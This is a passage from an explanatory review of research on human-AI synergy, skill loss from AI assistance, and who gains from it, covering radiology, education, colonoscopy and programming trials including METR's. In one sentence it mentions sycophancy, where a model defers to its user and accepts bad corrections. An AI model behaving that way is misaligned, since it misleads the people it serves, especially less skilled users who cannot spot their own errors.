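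Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. That raises the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. The radiologist has noticed the same shadow as the AI and, knowing the patient's history, puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1:4. If the AI's estimate is based only on that shadow, the radiologist has already counted the evidence and should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the AI's output as new evidence multiplies the odds by six and arrives at 60%. One who makes the same mistake but also gives the output only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √6, or about 2.4, and arrives at 38%, which is still almost twice the right answer.

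In this model, giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a decision worse. The estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any resulting change to the radiologist's decision is an improvement. Double counting, however, can push the estimate too far and turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case. Because of the two mistakes, the best choice for most cases was either the AI alone or a radiologist who could not see its advice. Radiologists with AI advice would have been the best choice for many more cases if they had combined the information correctly. The German mammography software avoids some of the problem by leaving a scan untagged when the classifier is unsure, which may be one reason radiologists gained from it.

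In an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), Alex Moehring describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence about right but underestimated the AI's. Moehring suggests teaching people to weigh probabilities better or training AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using.

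### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. A radiologist or a loan officer may use the same tool for years, and these experiments resemble only the beginning of that use.

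The reanalysis compares synergy with and without feedback:

| Experiments | *g* without feedback | *g* with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' model. Both intervals for experiments with feedback include negative values, and the estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 effect sizes. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

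An explanation can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. With feedback, people can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. For example, they might notice that the AI is often wrong when it cites a particular feature of an image. This account fits the data, but the evidence is correlational because none of the papers randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback. The experiments that provided it may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the factors in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

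They also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when the task offered clues to the AI's reliability. Many workplaces offer few such clues. A doctor may wait months to learn the outcome of a scan, or never learn it, and is less likely to hear about missed diseases than about false alarms.

### Letting a formula weigh the answers

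A formula can also combine the person's and the AI's answers, so that the person doesn't have to weigh them. The two judge each case separately, and the person can't neglect or double count the AI's advice because they never see it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 4,800 distorted photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens. The 145 participants chose one of 16 labels for each picture they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same pictures. The researchers then combined the answers of two people, two classifiers, or one of each.

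People and classifiers made different mistakes. The correlation between their underlying scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. The model shows how much this matters. Let *h* and *m* be the strength of the person's and the machine's signal, meaning how far the score for the right label stands above the scores for wrong ones, relative to the scores' spread. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two, the strength of the pair is

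√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

If both partners' signals have a strength of 1, the pair has a strength of 1.20 when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, but only 1.08 when the correlation is 0.7. An equally good partner who makes different mistakes adds more than twice as much as one who makes similar mistakes. But if the person's signal is only half as strong as the machine's, the person and machine together reach 1.01, so a second machine would be the better partner even though its mistakes resemble the first one's.

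The experiment confirmed this. Pairs made up of a person and a classifier beat pairs of people and pairs of classifiers, but only when the person and the classifier were close in accuracy. Either one could be the weaker partner. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible.

Confidence ratings made the combined answers much more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, a formula that used only the two chosen labels was right 63.6% of the time. A formula that also used both parties' confidence and corrected for the labels each tended to confuse was right 74.8% of the time. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a simpler formula that also weights each answer by confidence. Adding a person to a team of one or two machines improved the team even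 on pictures so distorted that most of the machines outperformed people.

The person gives up control to achieve these gains. The formula determines the final answer, and the person supplies one of its inputs, much as a labeller does. The most accurate arrangement may therefore not be one in which AI supports a person who stays in charge.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a compromise in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Every final decision then has the support of at least one person who reached it without seeing the AI's answer.

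Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One person and the AI each answer, and a second person decides when they disagree. The first person and the AI are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The second person decides 80% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 20.8 points and brings the total to 92.8%. This beats the AI alone and takes an average of 1.26 human judgements per case. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the same procedure gets 94.4% of cases right, which is slightly worse than the AI alone.

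### Talking to the AI

Most older experiments gave people a fixed piece of advice. With a chatbot, people can ask follow-up questions, point out errors or supply a missing fact. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models.

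Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16.

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. There was also synergy in the stricter sense, meaning that people with AI outperformed the better of the two. People with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, by roughly 8 points if one adds the estimated gain to people's average score. People with Llama scored about 16 points higher than people alone, who did better than Llama alone. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy was larger when the person was the stronger partner, but here it was also positive when the AI was stronger.

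People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so copying the models' answers does not fully explain the gain. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help because the user's objections and extra details lead the model to a better answer, or because explaining the problem makes the user think it through.

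Some people were consistently better than others at working with the models, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. People whose messages showed more attention to what information the model had or had misinterpreted got better answers from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. This is again a correlation, but it suggests a skill that one could try to teach.

Both models date from 2024. A current model would answer far more of these questions correctly by itself, leaving fewer mistakes for a person to correct. The questions also had fixed answers and didn't require knowledge of a particular patient, company or client, which is what people are most likely to know that the model doesn't.

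### Chess and forecasting

Chess shows how synergy can change as machines improve. In 1998, the year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops outperformed Hydra, one of the best chess machines of the time. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers and were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program's analysis to rely on. Brooks would probably have won his bet on a champion with a good chess tool, at least in those years.

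Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, top players now draw nearly all their games. Some of them may still contribute something, but this is hard to measure because chess seems to end in a draw when both sides play well. Human work has shifted to preparing before the game and improving the engines.

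Forecasting has recently reached the point where people and machines are about level. In FutureEval, a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots on questions about coming events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', where zero means equal performance:

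| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weak ones lowered the average.

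Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, which compares AI with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It argues that an AI which relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while superforecasters can recognise an overreaction. Its example is a question about the US Federal Reserve on which the superforecasters barely changed their estimate and turned out to be right. The article also cites the large leads that Metaculus professionals had held over the bots, but those leads had disappeared by 2026.

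Even if Good Judgment is right, its argument supports combining human and AI forecasts, because it implies that people and AI make different mistakes. They are now also about equally accurate, which is when Steyvers and colleagues' model predicts the largest gains over using two people or two machines. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, offers some evidence. Its AI system was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, but combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. This is synergy, though it may not be purely between people and AI, because some of the traders may have used AI themselves.

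## Does AI assistance build people's skills or erode them?

The experiments on synergy measured what people achieve while an AI is helping them. They reveal little about what the same people can do once the help is gone, the effect *of* the technology in Salomon and colleagues' terms. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- performance with the tool, meaning how well someone does while the AI is helping
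- performance afterwards without the tool, which can show that someone has lost a skill they already had
- skills never acquired, because the AI did the work from which a beginner would have learned

"Deskilling" can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it, and researchers need different comparisons to detect each. To find a loss, they can compare a person's unaided performance before and after a period with AI. To find a skill that someone never acquired, they need to compare that person with similar people who learned without AI. Suppose a trainee scores 30% before a course, 80% on exercises with AI, and 50% in an exam without it, but would have scored 60% in the exam after practising alone. She did well with AI and lost no earlier skill, but her exam score was 10 points lower than it would have been had she practised without it.

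### Learning something new

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without aids. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with a plain chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only textbooks and notes. The tutoring version's instructions included the correct solutions, the mistakes that teachers expected, and a direction to offer hints without giving the answer away.

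| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by almost half and lowered exam scores by 17%. These pupils learned less from the session than pupils with textbooks did, rather than forgetting mathematics they already knew. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, but its users learned no more than the textbook group. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam.

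The plain chatbot's mistakes seem to explain little of the poor exam results. It was right only 51% of the time when asked for an answer, but its error rate on a practice problem had little effect on how its users did on the matching exam question. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used it as a "crutch". The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" If this explanation is right, today's far more accurate models would not solve the problem, because pupils can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

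Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks in 35 minutes with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, this half scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other half. They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not.

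The gap was widest on debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library works.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found instead that access to AI helped students learn. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI tool. On a test immediately afterwards without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

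Cheating could account for part of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out students who admitted cheating reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but chance is harder to rule out as the explanation for the difference between the groups on that test (*p* = 0.068).

### Doctors who already have the skill

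Colonoscopy provides the best evidence on whether experts lose a skill when AI assists them. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while AI marks possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after, when they were also using AI for other patients.

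A fall of six points would be serious, since it means 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined. But the study only compared two periods, and if doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, their detection rate without AI would have fallen even if their skill hadn't changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

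| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they kept almost none of the gain once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors. They appear to have kept more than half of it in the last column because several of the doctors with low detection rates performed very few colonoscopies in the final phase, which raised the average. Experienced doctors showed no clear change in any phase.

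The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study but doesn't refute it. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Most of the doctors also performed only about 70 to 300 colonoscopies with the AI, and a skill practised for years may take longer than that to fade. Both studies involved few doctors, so one or two unusual people could noticeably affect the results.

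### Use that teaches and use that replaces effort

Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results with a model in which AI has two effects on a student. AI tutoring increases how much the student learns from each unit of effort, but AI ghostwriting removes a reason to make the effort, because the essay will be good anyway. Suppose AI explanations make every minute of study 30% more productive. A student who works as hard as before learns 30% more, but one who also hands over the writing and puts in 40% less effort learns 22% less (1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78).

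The students' chat logs fit this model. Among those who used the AI, 61% used it only for help with their own work, mostly to explain concepts; 9% only had it do the work for them; and 27% did both. In the first session, the 9% who only had it do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but this advantage was gone a week later when they wrote unaided. This group contained only about half a dozen people, though.

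Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used the AI | Programmers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
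| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the average programmer without AI. Those who repeatedly had the assistant fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were struggling from the start. The programmers in the first and fourth rows all pasted in AI-written code, but only those in the first row then tried to understand it. That row has only two people, so the 86% is anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that accepting an answer does less harm if the user then studies it.

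People choose how to use AI, so these comparisons may reflect differences between the people more than effects of the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. The researchers gave 585 adults a series of fraction problems. About half of the adults had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. The group that had lost the assistant solved 71% of those three problems, and the control group solved 77%.

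Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. This last group had practised unaided, much as the control group had, but scored 12 points higher than the control group. They must have differed from the average participant in some other way, such as motivation, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

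An earlier experiment in the same series found a gap of 17 points between people with and without AI, but much of it may be due to how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach that threshold. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only six of 191 from the AI group. The later experiment, which found the gap of six points, corrected this by testing everyone before they had AI.

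The best way to separate the effect of how people use AI from differences between the people themselves is to assign the method of use at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring learners to take notes. In four of them, learners steered towards doing their own thinking scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, students given written advice pasted in fewer questions but did no better on their exams.

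This is fairly good evidence that the way people use AI affects how much they learn. It does not show that they would learn more with a well-designed tutor than without AI, since in the Turkish experiment, one of the four successes, the tutor only matched the textbook. Similarly, *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a learning environment for competitive programming in which students write and run code. Their immediate gain was 0.56 standard deviations larger than that of students with a plain assistant, but not clearly larger than that of students with an AI acting as a teacher.

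The time students spend learning also matters. Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had a fixed period to study, and most used all of it whether or not they had AI. At home, students who finish early can stop. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on it as students without AI did just as well in exams.

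### Short trials and unreliable summaries

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research relevant to schools for the AI Hub for Education, found strong causal evidence in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its repository. Many of the other papers only describe how people use AI, and some compare groups that already differed. The review concludes that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when it produces their work, but that neither use has consistent effects.

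Few of the 52 papers followed students for long. Where the review reports lasting gains, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. A short trial could exaggerate the harm, because students who copy answers and then fail a test have no chance to change how they study. It could also miss most of the harm if students get into the habit of relying on AI and start each new topic without having mastered the last.

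One study in the review covers a longer period by using the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. On a mathematics platform used in US schools and colleges, some practice problems consist of text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and others involve graphs. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. A general decline in effort or ability would have affected both kinds, so AI is a plausible cause, although the researchers could not see who had used it.

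Broader summaries of the literature are much more favourable to AI, but they are hard to trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious errors, including impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Some of the underlying studies did not test AI's contribution. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions.

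AI companies' records of how people use their products can't settle the matter either. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records show which tasks people do with AI but not whether they are getting better at doing them alone. A skilled programmer who saves an hour and a beginner who learns nothing may leave similar logs. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their abilities, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

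### Skills worth giving up

Some losses of skill may not matter. Most people do less mental arithmetic than their grandparents did, and few would give up calculators to regain the skill. Someone who no longer has to memorise a procedure can spend the time on something more useful.

Shen and Tamkin accept this argument for part of programming. They left code writing out of their quiz because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI tools spread. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts instead, because people need these skills to notice errors in AI-written code. By this standard, the programmers in their experiment missed out on skills worth having.

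Whether it is acceptable for people to lose a skill depends partly on how often the tool fails. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user rarely needs to check it, whereas language models still make mistakes that are hard to predict. It also depends on what happens when the tool is unavailable or can't handle a situation. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would still be able to fly without it.

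The last consideration is whether people need the skill to learn others. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because children who struggle with them tend to struggle with later mathematics. An accountant might safely leave fractions to a machine, but a ten-year-old who did so could later have trouble with algebra.

These considerations lead to different conclusions for different people, so a skill may be worth keeping in a profession even if most of its members seldom use it. For example, a hospital might need only some of its doctors to be excellent at colonoscopy without AI, as long as it knows who they are and gives them enough practice.

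### Who will check the work later?

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole workplaces in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, which came out of a workshop of researchers, companies and officials, many of them from Singapore. They propose judging a whole workflow, meaning how people and AI divide tasks, hand work over and make decisions, because a gain in one task can create extra work elsewhere. They count a workflow as augmentation only if it meets six conditions.

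| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | Gains remain after counting the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work | The saving is really work moved to someone else |
| Meaningful human control | People have the competence, time, information and authority to overrule the AI, and can carry on without it | Approval becomes a formality |
| Accountability and recovery | Named people are responsible for decisions, errors and fallback plans | Nobody owns a mistake |
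| Deepening learning | Workers still gain expertise and judgement | Workers come to depend on the AI's answers |
| Career pathways | Beginners can still enter the job and move up | Junior roles disappear |
| Job purpose | Workers keep their motivation and sense of agency | The AI gets the interesting tasks and people get the rest |

An organisation can check the first three conditions when it introduces a system and at regular reviews. Checking the other three requires repeated measurements over years. The definition is therefore much more demanding than a positive augmentation effect, which a workflow could achieve while failing most of the six conditions.

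Wu and colleagues' main argument is that the tasks organisations can most safely delegate are also the ones on which junior workers develop the judgement to recognise a bad result. These tasks are frequent, follow a clear procedure and are easy to check. If AI takes them over, the organisation saves money now but later has nobody who can review the AI's work properly. The review procedure could stay the same while the people carrying it out become less able to find errors.

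The damage would take a long time to appear. Suppose reviewers in some profession work for 25 years after qualifying, so 4% retire each year. If proper training stopped today, 60% of reviewers in ten years would still have had it, and the quality of review might look acceptable. An employer also has little reason to pay for training that benefits whoever hires the worker next.

The paper illustrates a possible solution with social surveys. An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions and make a first attempt at coding the answers (sorting them into categories). Researchers would still design the survey and do their own initial coding before seeing the AI's, partly because the AI's version could anchor their judgement and partly to give junior researchers practice. The employer saves less time but gets people who can later tell whether the AI coded the answers sensibly.

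Wu and colleagues don't test their prediction, and the Singaporean labour statistics they cite show no sign of it so far. Openings for entry-level professional and technical jobs rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. But vacancy counts don't measure what new workers learn on the job.

Experiments support parts of the argument. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned least about debugging, a skill code reviewers particularly need. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not that of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts rather than just accept them.

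The weakest step is the assumption that people must learn to review AI's work by doing the routine work themselves. They might learn faster by looking for errors in a collection of AI mistakes and getting immediate feedback on which ones they missed, much as pilots practise rare emergencies in a simulator. An employer could test this by training one group of beginners on each method, planting errors in the AI's work, and counting how many each group catches.

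## Who gains capability from AI assistance?

Who gains capability from AI assistance depends partly on which groups one compares. AI assistance can bring beginners closer to experts while also strengthening employers relative to their employees, or the companies with the best models relative to everyone else.

### Beginners and experts

Some of the best-known results suggest that AI helps the least skilled people most. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) cites a field study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI assistance made 5,179 customer service agents 14% more productive on average. The least skilled agents gained 34%, while the best gained very little. Likewise, in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI.

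Studies of programmers at work are less consistent. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the public work of about 100,000 US developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) in their data. Senior developers who used AI that much made 6.2% more commits (saved sets of changes) than they would have without it. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, although the newest used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers spot the AI's mistakes more quickly. In Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti concludes that "Beginners hardly benefit at all", a slightly stronger claim than a non-significant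 result can support.

Two studies with more recent data disagree. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found larger percentage gains among less active developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found gains at a software company of 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the grade above, but these differences could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, about 86%.

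One team measured experience by years on the code-sharing site GitHub, another by recent activity and the third by job title. A less active developer may still be an expert. The managers had written little code before, but many presumably knew what good code looks like. AI may therefore be especially useful to people who can judge work but lack the time to produce it.

The difference in output between experts and beginners can grow even if beginners gain more in percentage terms. Suppose a beginner finishes 10 tasks a month and an expert finishes 40. If AI raises the beginner's output by 50% and the expert's by 30%, the beginner finishes 15 tasks and the expert finishes 52. The expert now finishes about 3.5 times as many tasks as the beginner, down from 4 times, but the difference between them has grown from 30 tasks to 37.

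An proposes that who gains depends on how complex the task is. On routine work, such as standard emails, beginners gain more because AI gives them competent answers that experts could have written themselves. On complex work, such as designing a large program, experts gain more because the user has to define the problem and notice plausible mistakes. Sycophancy could widen this gap, because a model that defers to its user will accept bad corrections from beginners as well as good ones from experts.

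An cites an experiment with 758 management consultants as support. On tasks that AI could do well, the consultants all gained about equally. On tasks beyond AI's abilities, those who relied on it did worse than those who worked without it, and less skilled consultants made this mistake more often. An's own evidence comes from informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and he presents the proposal as a hypothesis.

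To test it, researchers could give experts and beginners tasks of varying complexity, with and without AI, and calculate

change in the gap = (*E*₁ − *N*₁) − (*E*₀ − *N*₀)

Here *E* and *N* are the average scores of experts and novices, 1 means with AI, and 0 means without. The change should be negative on routine tasks and positive on complex ones. The researchers would have to rate the tasks' complexity beforehand, because otherwise they could call any task complex after seeing that experts gained more from AI.

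The existing evidence fits the proposal only partly. Novices with AI have beaten unaided experts on some very hard biology questions, and AI has slowed expert programmers down on complex work. A better predictor of who gains might be how the AI's ability at a task compares with the person's, and whether the person can tell when the AI is wrong. On this view, a beginner can gain a great deal by following the AI on a hard task that it does well. As models improve, this will apply to more tasks. An agrees, but expects experts to keep their advantage in the most valuable work.

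### METR's trials with programmers

The most careful experiments on expert programmers come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

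Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

These conditions made it hard for an AI tool to help. The developers knew the code extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. He and colleagues also found that AI helped much less with old code than with new. In parts of the company's software from before 2022, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer parts. The METR trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether they would have gained more than the experts.

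METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

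Both later intervals include zero. But the second trial probably underestimates how much AI helped, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks unaided. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

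Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so the average saving is 21.5%. If the developer doesn't submit those three to a study because they dread doing them without AI, the measured saving falls to 5%.

Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more. The developers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they valued it, but not how much time they saved, since the first group had felt faster while working more slowly.

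METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about how AI affected the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference may come from people using AI for things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might have it build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but isn't very important to the project. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

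### More code, few more releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

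He and colleagues followed 802 developers and compared changes in output between those who had started using AI and those who were not using it in the same months. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came at the same time for everyone, and AI may or may not have caused it. The heaviest users made about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. The added changes were larger than before, so developers had not met the target by splitting up their work.

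Each reviewer's load doubled, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes later, but that measure misses faults that take a long time to appear.

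Demirer and colleagues studied whether the additional code reaches users. Using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
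|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

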